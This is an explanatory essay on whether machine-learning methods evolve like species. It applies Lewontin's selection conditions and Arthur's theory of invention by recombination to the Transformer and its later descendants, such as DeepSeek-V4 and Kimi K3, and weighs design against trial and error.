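# Does AI progress work like evolution? Recombination of earlier methods and deliberate design

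## What it means to say that AI methods evolve

Most of today's artificial intelligence is built with machine learning, in which people fit a program to examples instead of writing out the steps. Its methods change fast, and new systems reuse much of older ones. For example, a language model from 2026 will often contain a component that someone proposed in 2020 by combining an idea from 2016 with another from 2017. Researchers often describe this process as evolution. Sometimes they mean little more than gradual change. Sometimes they make the stronger claim that methods change in the way species do, because variants differ, pass on their features and leave unequal numbers of descendants. This stronger claim can be tested, and parts of it could turn out to be false.

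People were comparing machines to evolving species before there were computers. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler treated the lever as the ancestor of all machinery and the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He proposed that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He also pointed to useless leftover parts in some machines as signs of their descent. The letter is at least partly a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine. But the idea that machines are selected for their usefulness to people has lasted, and so has the idea of tracing a machine's ancestry through its parts.

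### The parts of a machine-learning system

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a large table of numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The weights start random, and training gradually adjusts them so that the network makes smaller errors on example data.

A network's architecture, which is set before training, consists of the operations the network applies and the connections between them. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes a typical one. The paper's middle-sized model has 24 layers, each 2,048 numbers wide, and about 1.27 billion weights. Every layer contains attention, an operation that lets each position in a text draw on other positions. It also has a normalisation step that keeps the numbers in a workable range, a scheme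 for encoding word order, and a block built around a function called SwiGLU. These are all components, parts that a researcher can take out of one system and put into another. The optimiser, the rule for adjusting weights during training, is also a component, though it is not part of the architecture.

A recipe is the architecture, data, optimiser, settings and code needed to produce a trained model again, but not the model's weights. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, used one recipe to train a 1.2-billion-weight model on about 23 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They then changed one part of the recipe, or occasionally two, and trained again. They compared the results on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Theirs averages twelve tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning.

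Replacing SwiGLU with a close relative, GeGLU, changed the average score from 0.4829 to 0.4834. Three runs of the unchanged recipe, differing only in their random starting points and the order of the data, had a standard deviation of about 0.002, so a difference of 0.0005 is well within random variation. An ablation is the same kind of experiment on a finished design, in which the experimenter removes or changes one component and measures how much the score changes.

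### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to its logical skeleton. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the result perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, put it, evolution by natural selection needs:

- variation: the individuals in a population differ in their form, workings or behaviour;
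- differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates;
- heritability: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will change as long as all of these conditions hold. They don't include genes. Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, and he named culture as one thing that could produce it. Selection also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in surplus broth and one divides faster, selection still occurs. Likewise, a newer research method can overtake an older one without anyone withdrawing the older paper.

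The activation function, a small component of a neural network, shows how a research field might meet the conditions. It is a fixed curve that the network applies to every number between one multiplication and the next. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer and could represent only straight-line relations. *What comes after transformers?* (2024), a survey of the field's methods, dates the common use of two S-shaped curves, the sigmoid and tanh, from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat away from zero, with a slope of about 0.01 at an input of 3. Training sends an error signal backwards through the network and multiplies it by this slope at every layer, so in a deep network the signal can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the early layers. Practitioners call this the vanishing gradient problem.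 The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which the survey dates to 2010, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for every positive input.

Suppose that each year's papers at a conference form a generation, as Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, picture it. Some papers use tanh and others ReLU, which gives variation. Authors mostly take over the function that they find in the work they build on, which gives heritability. If papers with ReLU attract more imitators, there is differential fitness. Write *p* for ReLU's share of this year's papers, and let each ReLU paper find *w* times as many imitators as a tanh paper. Next year's share is then

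*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

In an invented example where ReLU starts with a share of 10 per cent and *w* = 3, its share rises to 25 per cent after one year, then to 50, 75 and 90 per cent over the next three. If *w* is 1, the share stays at 10 per cent. If authors ignored earlier papers and chose their functions at random, ReLU's early popularity would not affect its share in the next generation.

Counts of this kind are rare. For optimisers, *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) counted how many preprints mentioned each one in the title or abstract. In 2015, seven mentioned Adam and five mentioned Adagrad, an older optimiser. In 2020, the figures were 119 and 24. Both counts grew along with the field, but the ratio of Adam to Adagrad rose from 1.4 to about 5. The measure is crude. It includes five papers with "Adam" in 2013, the year before the optimiser was published, and a paper that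 mentions a method in its abstract may not have used it.

Activation functions exist in many variants, and *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) catalogues 400 of them. The first Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, used ReLU. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes the later change to GELU, a smoothed relative, in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. SwiGLU, which came after GELU, computes two versions of its input, applies a smooth curve to one and multiplies the two together, so that one acts as a gate on the other. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists it among the most popular functions of its kind in modern large models.

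A method's fitness here means the rate at which other people copy it, and they copy for many reasons. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) measured 42.95 for the SwiGLU function and 42.79 for GELU, but chose GELU because SwiGLU seemed to run more slowly. Most of the slowness turned out to come from a layer size of 5,456, which did not divide evenly among the working units of the graphics chip, and the paper recommended SwiGLU for future models. By contrast, *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) found that SwiGLU brought only marginal gains in its image model, but kept it for consistency with other modern architectures.

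### Copying well enough to keep the gains

A population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions without accumulating improvements. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that the conditions are minimal and that evolution by natural selection also needs copying of high, though not perfect, fidelity. If a method has twenty details that all have to be right, and each survives copying 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of the copies are intact, and improvements are lost about as fast as they arise. At 99.9 per cent per detail, 98 per cent of the copies are intact and improvements can accumulate. Living cells copy far more accurately, with at most about one mutation in ten billion base pairs per generation, according to Boudry and Friederich.

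Computer code copies practically without error. A method described only in a paper is copied less reliably, because the reader has to guess whatever the description omits. Even when a component is copied exactly, its advantage may not carry over. Zhao and colleagues trained nineteen altered versions of a Transformer with their shared recipe, nearly all of them based on changes whose inventors had reported an improvement. After correction for the number of comparisons, two convincingly beat the baseline, and one of those two then failed to train at 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the recipe to suit each change, so some of the failures might have done better with their own settings. This is a reason for caution about any single result, and it also suggests that reproducing an improvement often requires faithfully copying more than the component.

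### Which thing evolves?

Lewontin's conditions apply to populations, and AI has at least three candidate populations: published methods, trained models, and laboratories or researchers.

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) treats each published architecture as an organism. Architectures vary in their design choices, are selected by their benchmark scores, and pass components to later work through citation and code reuse. In this analogy, a method can have any number of parents. SwiGLU has at least two, the gated linear unit of 2016 and the Swish activation function of 2017.

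*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats the trained model, with all its weights, as the organism. In this account, a model reproduces when developers fine-tune it (train it further on new data), distil it (train another model to imitate it) or use it as the basis for the next generation. Dalla Riva counts a change of architecture as a mutation in a line of models, whereas for Spiro it would directly alter the organism's inherited design.

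Ancestry can be much simpler when it is traced through fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, a 2026 paper, defines a tree in which every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and starts from that parent's weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that models from the same family have more traits in common than unrelated models. A fine-tuned model starts with what its parent learned in training, whereas animals do not genetically pass on what they have learned.

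Laboratories and researchers also vary and compete, and students pick up habits from their supervisors. But there are few laboratories, a successful one usually grows instead of multiplying, and it is hard to say what would count as a birth. Of the three, they fit Lewontin's conditions least well, even though much of the competition in AI is between them.

Biologists have had the same trouble with their units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates questions about replicators, the things that get copied, from those about interactors, the things that interact with the environment and do well or badly in it. In AI, the trained model is tested on benchmarks and used by customers, while rival groups often copy only the method behind it.

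Success at one level can also mean failure at another. In a fungus that Lewontin describes, a mutant particle spreads within cells at the expense of the normal kind, but a fungus that carries only the mutant dies. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps a good method secret may prosper while the method leaves no descendants elsewhere. Whether AI evolves therefore depends on which unit we consider. To study how the field's methods change over time, the published method is the natural unit, and trained models are the bodies in which researchers test it.

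Two other comparisons use the same vocabulary for different subjects. One treats the training of a single network as evolution. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, to a selective force that strengthens useful patterns in a random starting network. Dalla Riva instead classes training as development, like the growth of an embryo, which seems more accurate because a training run adjusts one network rather than breeding a population of them. The other comparison uses biological evolution as a benchmark for the computing power AI requires. Forecasters estimate how much computation went into evolving brains and ask when computers will have done as much. This has no bearing on how one method descends from another.

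### Trial or understanding

Lewontin's conditions don't specify where new variants come from or who selects among them, so a field that meets them all could progress in either of two ways. In the first, researchers combine and alter existing parts, test the results and keep what works. Any explanation of why it works comes later. In the second, engineers know what is wrong with the current system, work out a remedy and build it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find an early version of the design idea in a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected artificial organisms to evolve far faster than living ones because innovation would come from design and acquired traits would pass on directly.

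The activation functions give some support to each picture. The vanishing gradient is a clear reason to prefer ReLU to tanh in a deep network, and an engineer who understood it could have predicted the result. The choice of SwiGLU over GELU looks more like trial and error, at least judging by its lead of 0.16 points. Boudry and Friederich likewise describe aircraft as the result partly of trial and error and partly of an explicit understanding of aerodynamics. The two pictures lead to different expectations, but both can be partly right, and the proportion is still to be determined.

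The most direct test of whether AI progress comes from design or from trial and error is how well engineers can predict which changes will help. If they understand their systems, they should be able to make such predictions, and most of the changes they test should help. If progress comes mainly from trial and error, most attempts should fail, including those that experts thought were promising.

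If AI methods develop by recombination, nearly every part of a new system should be traceable to an older one. Some parts can also survive out of habit, like Butler's leftover organs. Designers reuse parts too, so reuse alone is weak evidence for recombination. Components with no clear ancestor, and components that remain after the reason for them has gone, do more to distinguish recombination from deliberate design.

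Selection by trial requires many variants in circulation and continued sorting after publication, as other groups copy some methods and drop the rest. If design dominates, designers do most of the sorting before publication, in their heads or on paper, so most published methods should work.

Pace is the least decisive of the four. Accumulation suggests many small gains, perhaps arriving faster as the stock of parts grows, but a lucky combination can also produce a jump. Design suggests a jump whenever somebody solves a problem outright, though careful engineers often advance by small steps.

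## New systems from old parts: Arthur's theory and the Transformer

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, spent about thirteen years looking for a theory of how technologies arise. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) argued that people make new technologies by combining existing ones, and that they occasionally learn to use a natural phenomenon nobody has used before.

One of Arthur's examples is the laser printer. In the early 1970s Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted to print images from a computer. The line printers of the time were in effect computer-driven typewriters, which could not print images or change the size of the type. Starkweather's idea was to have a computer steer a laser beam to paint the image onto the drum of a Xerox copier. Computers, lasers and xerographic copying already existed, but combining them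 created new problems, which Arthur (2016) lists in *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution*. Starkweather had to modulate the beam and move it very fast. He used a mirror to move it, but then had to align the mirror's facets, which he did with optics. Arthur thinks that in most invention, the inventor picks a principle, finds parts for it, and then does the same for each problem the parts create.

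The parts of a technology are themselves technologies. A laser printer contains a laser, and the laser contains mirrors and a power supply that other people developed for other uses. The printer could in turn become part of something larger, though most inventions never do. If inventions consist of earlier inventions, having more parts should make more inventions possible. The sociologist William Ogburn argued this in 1922, pointing out that nobody could have invented the streetcar with the materials and skills of the last ice age.

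The ice age example also shows why Arthur needs the second half of his theory. No one could make a magnetic resonance scanner by rearranging flint and obsidian. Physicists first had to discover that they could influence the spin of certain atomic nuclei and measure the result. Engineers then built a device that used this effect, and the device became a part that later inventions could use.

### Arthur's case against gradual change

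Darwin held that complex organs form by "numerous, successive, slight modifications". A new species of finch comes from an older one whose beak changed a little at a time, and the birds could eat with their beaks at every stage. Since the 1860s, people have tried to explain technology the same way. On this account, designers try different solutions to a problem, the better ones survive, and the differences add up.

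Arthur thinks small, accumulated changes cannot explain radical inventions such as the jet engine. A piston engine burns fuel in separate bursts inside its cylinders and turns a propeller. A jet engine burns fuel continuously in a stream of compressed air and gets its thrust from the exhaust. No series of slightly altered piston engines, each able to fly an aeroplane, ends in a jet. But engineers could build a jet engine from compressors, turbines and burners, which they already had. Arthur's other example, the laser, is weaker. He says it did not branch off from anything, but physicists developed it from the maser, which amplifies microwaves by the same principle, and at first called it an optical maser.

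Even if Arthur is right about the jet engine, his argument only counts against gradual change from a single parent, not against selection. Lewontin's conditions don't limit the size of a variation or the number of parents, and Arthur's account meets them fairly well, since inventors try combinations, keep the useful ones and build further on a few. So he goes too far when he calls the process "not at all Darwinian". In his milder 2016 version, biology also combines parts, and a technology goes through a good deal of Darwinian refinement once it exists. Jet engines, for example, were quite simple at first and now have tens of thousands of parts.

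For AI, this suggests checking how many separate lines of work a new architecture draws on and how much it differs from the most similar existing architecture.

### Where the Transformer's parts came from

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a system for translating English into German and French. The best translation systems of the time were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary, called the hidden state, from each word to the next. The best-known kind of recurrent network, long short-term memory, dates from 1997.

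In 2014 two groups each joined a pair of recurrent networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The decoder worked only from a fixed-size summary, which was a problem for long sentences. Later that year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the decoder access to the encoder's state for every source word. In this method, called attention, the decoder took a weighted average of those states for each output word, with the largest weights on the source words that mattered most.

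Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* follows attention through the next three years. In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues tried several ways of computing the weights. The simplest was a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues applied attention within a single sentence, which is now called self-attention, but kept it inside a recurrent network. The same year Ankur Parikh and colleagues published an attention model with no recurrent network. One of Parikh's co-authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed to the Transformer team that they replace recurrence with self-attention.

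The team took over many parts essentially unchanged:

- the encoder-decoder layout, from the translation systems of 2014;
- residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that signals can bypass the layer, from an image-recognition network that Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2016;
- layer normalisation, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2016;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one of them, from Nitish Srivastava and colleagues in 2014;
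- the Adam optimiser, from Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba in 2015;
- label smoothing, which trains the network to be a little less certain of its answers, from another image-recognition paper of 2015;
- subword tokens, which split rare words into common fragments, from Rico Sennrich and colleagues in 2015.

They altered other parts. The attention formula is Luong's dot product with one addition. Each position in the text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network takes the dot product of one position's query with every position's key, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

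softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each query, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by √*d*. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of *d*. In the Transformer *d* is 64, so scores typically differ by about 8, and softmax would turn a difference of 8 into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 between two weights. Nearly all the weight would go to one position, where the slope of softmax is close to zero, and training would stall much as it does with tanh. After division by √64 = 8, the typical difference is 1 and the ratio is 2.7 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues name scaled dot-product attention as their own, but describe it as identical to the older dot-product attention apart from the scaling factor.

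The Transformer also changed how word order is encoded. A convolutional translation network published earlier in 2017 had given each position in a sentence its own learned list of numbers. The Transformer team instead used fixed sine and cosine waves of different lengths. They also tried learned positions and got almost the same results.

The new component is multi-head attention. The network makes eight smaller versions of the queries, keys and values, runs attention separately on each, and joins the results. One of these attention heads might link a verb to its object while another links a pronoun to the name it stands for. The Transformer also uses no recurrence or convolution, and Vaswani and colleagues believed it was the first model of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention.

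The paper's ablations give a rough idea of how much some of these parts contributed. They use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The standard model scored 25.8. It scored 24.9 with a single attention head, 25.7 with learned positions, and 24.6 without dropout, which the team had borrowed. No experiment put recurrence back into the Transformer, so the ablations do not measure the effect of removing it, which was the team's boldest change.

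The Transformer fits Arthur's theory well by the first of the two checks, because it combined many earlier methods from translation, image recognition and general work on training. It was a much smaller leap than the jet engine by the second check. Researchers first added attention to a recurrent network, then added a simpler version, then added one that linked words within the same sentence, and then built a small model entirely from attention, and each of these systems worked. Gundersen calls the Transformer "a modest conceptual leap", which seems fair.

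### The reason for dropping recurrence

A recurrent network cannot compute its hidden state at the tenth word until it has the state at the ninth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network can convert all the words of a sentence into numbers at once, but must compute the hidden states in order and, in training, send the error signal back through them one at a time. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, however many processors are available. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at the same time, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity unused.

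Vaswani and colleagues gave this as the main reason for their design. A self-attention layer connects all positions in a fixed number of steps. It also links any two words directly. In a recurrent network, a signal from the first word to the fiftieth passes through every state in between, and such long paths make the link harder to learn. The Transformer is in this respect a work of engineering, because its makers identified a defect in existing systems, worked out which part caused it, and removed that part. Three earlier designs, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already pursued the same aim, using convolutions to reduce sequential computation.

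The removal created new problems, and several of the altered and new parts address them. Attention treats a sentence as an unordered collection, so the team had to supply the word order in another way. Averaging over many positions blurs the detail, so they introduced multiple heads to counteract that. They chose dot products because highly optimised code for multiplying matrices already existed. In March 2017, a large comparison by other Google researchers had found that a slower formula, additive attention, worked best overall. Plain dot products do worse than additive attention when queries are long, and the scaling factor was meant to correct this. Starkweather's mirror had also created problems that he then had to solve.

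There was plenty of trial as well. According to the paper's note on who did what, Niki Parmar designed and tested "countless model variants".

The argument for self-attention also depended on the text being short relative to the width of the network's layers. For a text of *n* tokens and layers *d* numbers wide, self-attention needs about *n*²*d* operations per layer and recurrence about *nd*², a ratio of *n*/*d*. For a sentence of 50 tokens and the Transformer's width of 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations. Vaswani and colleagues noted that sentences in translation nearly always had fewer tokens than the layer width. For very long texts, they suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens but left that for later work.

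### Nine years of replacements

Current models do read very long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights, describes two models that can take in a million tokens. The layers of the larger one, V4-Pro, are 7,168 numbers wide, so *n*/*d* is about 140 at full length. DeepSeek still calls the architecture a Transformer, but most of the original parts have changed.

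| Part of the 2017 Transformer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Attention to every available token | Attention to compressed stretches of text and the latest 128 tokens |
| Several heads, dot products and softmax | Kept |
| Sine and cosine waves added to the input | Rotary encoding, applied to part of each query and key |
| One feed-forward block with ReLU in each layer | 385 feed-forward blocks with SwiGLU in each layer, of which each token uses 7 |
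| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, which rescales numbers without first subtracting their average |
| Residual connections | Manifold-constrained hyper-connections |
| Adam | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the rest |
| Dropout | Not among the published training settings |
| Subword tokens | Kept |

The 385 blocks in each layer form a mixture of experts. A small routing network picks six of them for each token and one more is always active, so a model with 1.6 trillion weights uses only 49 billion at a time. Noam Shazeer, the second author of the Transformer paper, had published a mixture-of-experts layer with other colleagues earlier in 2017. The Transformer paper compares its results with those of a rival translation system built around that layer, which scored 26.03 on English to German against 28.4 for the large Transformer. Mixture-of-experts layers are now a standard part of models descended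 from the Transformer.

ReLU has moved in a similar way. SwiGLU replaced it in the feed-forward blocks, but DeepSeek uses ReLU in a new part of V4, the indexer, which selects the stretches of text to attend to. In roughly half of V4-Pro's attention layers, the model compresses every 4 tokens into one entry. A text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries, which the indexer scores, passing the top 1,024 to the attention step. In the other layers, the model compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the roughly 7,800 entries that result. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, much as Vaswani and colleagues had suggested. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as the previous version, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for past text.

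Residual connections survived almost unchanged for a long time, and in 2026 two laboratories replaced them in different ways. DeepSeek began with hyper-connections, a 2025 proposal that carries several parallel copies of the signal past each layer and mixes them with a learned table of numbers. With many layers, training often became unstable. DeepSeek's engineers therefore required every row and column of the table to add up to 1, with no negative entries. Such tables cannot amplify a signal, however many are applied in succession. Without this limit, an amplification of 5 per cent per layer would grow to a factor of about 20 over V4-Pro's 61 layers. The engineers enforced the rule with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which dates from the 1960s. The design therefore combines a recent idea, an old piece of mathematics and an explicit theory of why training became unstable.

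Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, took a different approach in its model Kimi K3. An ordinary residual connection adds the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot's replacement, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Attention began as a way to select among words and is now also used to select among layers, so the method combines two of the Transformer's own parts. Moonshot AI offers Attention Residuals as a "drop-in replacement" that others can use in their own systems, and reports consistent gains at different scales.

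Several laboratories are changing their optimisers at once. Adam adjusts each weight separately, while Muon, from 2024, treats a whole table of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot trained an earlier model with MuonClip, a variant that adds a limit on attention scores to keep training stable. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 but left out the limit because V4 already normalises its queries and keys. It kept AdamW, a close relative of Adam, for a few modules, and scaled Muon's updates so that it could reuse its AdamW settings. For the next version, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results from applying Muon to each attention head separately, and notes the same advantage in Kimi K3 and in GLM 5, a model from a third Chinese laboratory.

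In one respect this looks like the refinement that Arthur expects after an invention, because every version is a working Transformer that differs from the last in a few places. DeepSeek changed the attention, the residual connections and the optimiser between V3 and V4, and left the mixture of experts nearly as it was. But many of the replacements came from outside the line of models that adopted them, unlike the changes in Darwin's finches.

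### The return of recurrence

The 2017 team's boldest change was to remove recurrence, and a recent model partly reverses it. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights built around Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. A linear attention layer is recurrent, meaning that it stores what it has read in a fixed-size state and updates that state with each token. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers are of this kind, and the other 24 use the older form of attention, which looks up individual tokens.

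The old objection to recurrence was that it blocked parallel computation, and the new layers avoid it by being mathematically simpler. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the equations for Mamba-2, a closely related design from a family called state-space models. Its state *H* is a table of numbers. At step *t* the layer shrinks the old state by a factor *a*, adds the new input *u* along a direction *b*, and reads out a result *r* along a direction *c*:

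*H*ₜ = *a*ₜ*H*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*u*ₜᵀ,  *r*ₜ = *H*ₜᵀ*c*ₜ

Unlike long short-term memory, this recurrence does not pass the state through a nonlinear function at each step, so one can multiply out the whole sequence in advance. The second input, for instance, contributes to the fourth output with a weight of (*c*₄ · *b*₂)*a*₃*a*₄. A chip can compute such weights for many pairs of positions at once, in blocks, without going through the states one by one. The revived recurrence is also related to attention, because *c*₄ · *b*₂ is a dot product between a vector that reads from the state at the later position and one that writes to it at the earlier position, much like a query and a key.

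A fixed state saves memory, but the model can no longer look up an exact word from far back. Developers therefore combine fixed-state layers with ordinary attention layers. Solar Open 2, a Korean model, has three linear attention layers for each ordinary one. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), it needs about a quarter of the memory and computation that ordinary attention in every layer would require. The design changed so much that only about 2.3 per cent of the weights could start from those of the previous model, although much of the method carried over. Other hybrids use state-space layers. Jamba, from 2024, has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, and *HydraHead* (2026) cites Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 model that also combines Mamba with a Transformer and a mixture of experts.

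Position encoding shows how one part can depend on another. Vaswani and colleagues needed it because they had removed recurrence. Kimi K3 has no position encoding, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that omitted it entirely. Solar Open 2 omits it too. A plausible explanation is that recurrent layers read tokens in order and so give the model the order without a position encoding.

Hybrids of all kinds have become common. Tan and colleagues classified 58 model releases by how they handle earlier text. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to September. These figures are only a rough guide, because the releases were chosen by hand and some of the hybrids mix two kinds of ordinary attention with no recurrence. Of the eleven models they list among the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026,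 five contain recurrent layers, and all eleven can still look up individual stretches of text. The changes haven't all gone in one direction. MiniMax, another laboratory, went from a hybrid with linear attention to full attention, and then to a mixture of full and sparse attention, in which each token consults only part of the text.

In November 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It kept the 69 linear layers and replaced the DeepSeek attention in the other 24 with a newer type, also from DeepSeek.

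### Whether the claim is empty

A critic could accept this genealogy but object that a historian could construct one for any invention. The historian can look for earlier things that resemble the invention's pieces, and divide any piece that has no ancestor into smaller pieces that do. Arthur makes his claim even harder to refute by saying that inventors use parts that exist "or can be made to exist", which covers every possible part.

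The objection is more serious for software than for jet engines. Every program reduces to a few logical operations, so every program is trivially a combination of old parts. Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak ran a simulation that built complicated circuits from a single type of logic gate. Larger components are also easy to redescribe as old parts. Vaswani and colleagues say their model dispenses with convolutions entirely, but a few pages later they mention that its feed-forward block is equivalent to two convolutions of width one.

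Arthur's theory that new systems are built from old parts can be tested only if we define "part" and "ancestor" in advance. A reasonable rule for machine learning is that a part is something researchers name and swap as a unit, and that it is inherited if an earlier publication used it for the same job and the researchers reusing it knew of that work. Under this rule, the theory would be wrong if important architectures mostly depended on parts with no such record, for example if someone derived a whole network from a mathematical theory and its parts matched nothing in earlier use. The Transformer fits the theory, since "Attention Is All You Need" cites a source for nearly every part. But the Transformer is also the most famous case in the field, and a fair test would need a sample of architectures that weren't chosen because their ancestry is easy to trace.

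The theory also has consequences for timing. If a shortage of parts holds inventions back, they should appear soon after their last part becomes available. Nearly all the Transformer's borrowed parts date from 2014 to 2017, which fits this prediction. Some later cases fit less well. DeepSeek's version of Muon includes a momentum method from 1983, and Sinkhorn-Knopp had been available for about half a century before anyone used it to stabilise residual connections. In these cases the parts already existed, but researchers had no problem they needed them for, or lacked the computing power to run into it. If most inventions were like this, Arthur's account of where parts come from would still be true, but it would explain little about when inventions happen.

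A third requirement is that parts stay useful when they move to a new system. Arthur compares technology to chemistry, where the same molecule can take part in many reactions. Similarly, RMSNorm, mixtures of experts and Muon work in models from several laboratories. But most of the modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested showed no clear gain after being transferred. The limit on attention scores in MuonClip helped in Kimi K2 but was unnecessary in DeepSeek-V4. The parts of a neural network are evidently less independent than molecules, and a new combination often needs adjustment before it works.

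None of these tests requires choosing between recombination and design. In Arthur's account, the inventor is a problem-solver who knows what the parts are for, and the removal of recurrence fits that description well. The genealogy does rule out the idea that engineers design from scratch.

### Newly captured phenomena

Arthur's second source of novelty, the discovery of new natural phenomena, is harder to find in AI because a neural network is arithmetic. But researchers do find regularities in trained networks that nobody had predicted from the arithmetic, and then use them.

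The best candidate is the effect of scale. Vaswani and colleagues tried their model at three widths, and it scored 24.5, 25.8 and 26.0. They remarked that, "as expected, bigger models are better", and gave the effect no further attention. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured it over a huge range of sizes and found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computing power grow. This made the effect usable, because a laboratory can train a series of small models, extend the curve and estimate how a model a thousand times more expensive will perform before paying for it.

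Developers now rely on this regularity when they describe their work. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's new architecture, training methods and data together give it about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, meaning the improvement a model gets from a given amount of computation. This figure makes sense only if performance depends on computation in a regular way.

The effect of scale may not be quite what Arthur meant by a captured phenomenon, for two reasons. The first is that nuclear spin existed before anyone built a scanner, whereas the scaling curve is a fact about artefacts and may depend on the kind of data that people train them on. This doubt seems minor, since engineers often exploit effects that appear only in made things, such as the behaviour of a transistor. The second and more substantial reason is that a captured phenomenon normally ends up inside a device that others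 can use as a part, but scale is more like a rule for deciding how large to make the device. It adds nothing to the list of components, although it changes which components are worth having. Gundersen describes the Transformer in these terms, as a simplification of the best existing ideas into a model that people could train on a larger scale.

A more recent discovery has led more directly to new parts. Language models answer hard problems better when they first write out a long chain of reasoning, and up to a point, longer reasoning improves the answers further. Developers captured this effect by training models to reason at length, and DeepSeek-V4 has three settings for how much reasoning to do. Long reasoning produces long texts, and the computation ordinary attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek gives this as a reason for redesigning attention in V4.

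## Blind variation, guided variation and design

Two researchers can build the same new system from the same old parts, one testing it to confirm a calculation that it will run faster and the other testing it with no idea whether it will help. Both systems have the same ancestry, so tracing their parts cannot distinguish design from trial and error. To do that, we need to know how much the researchers could foresee.

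### Campbell: blind but not random

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* quotes his three requirements: a way of introducing variation, "a consistent selection process", and a way of preserving and reproducing the selected variations. A person with a problem produces ideas, checks them against some standard and keeps the ones that meet it. Campbell concluded that more trials, and more varied ones, make a useful innovation more likely.

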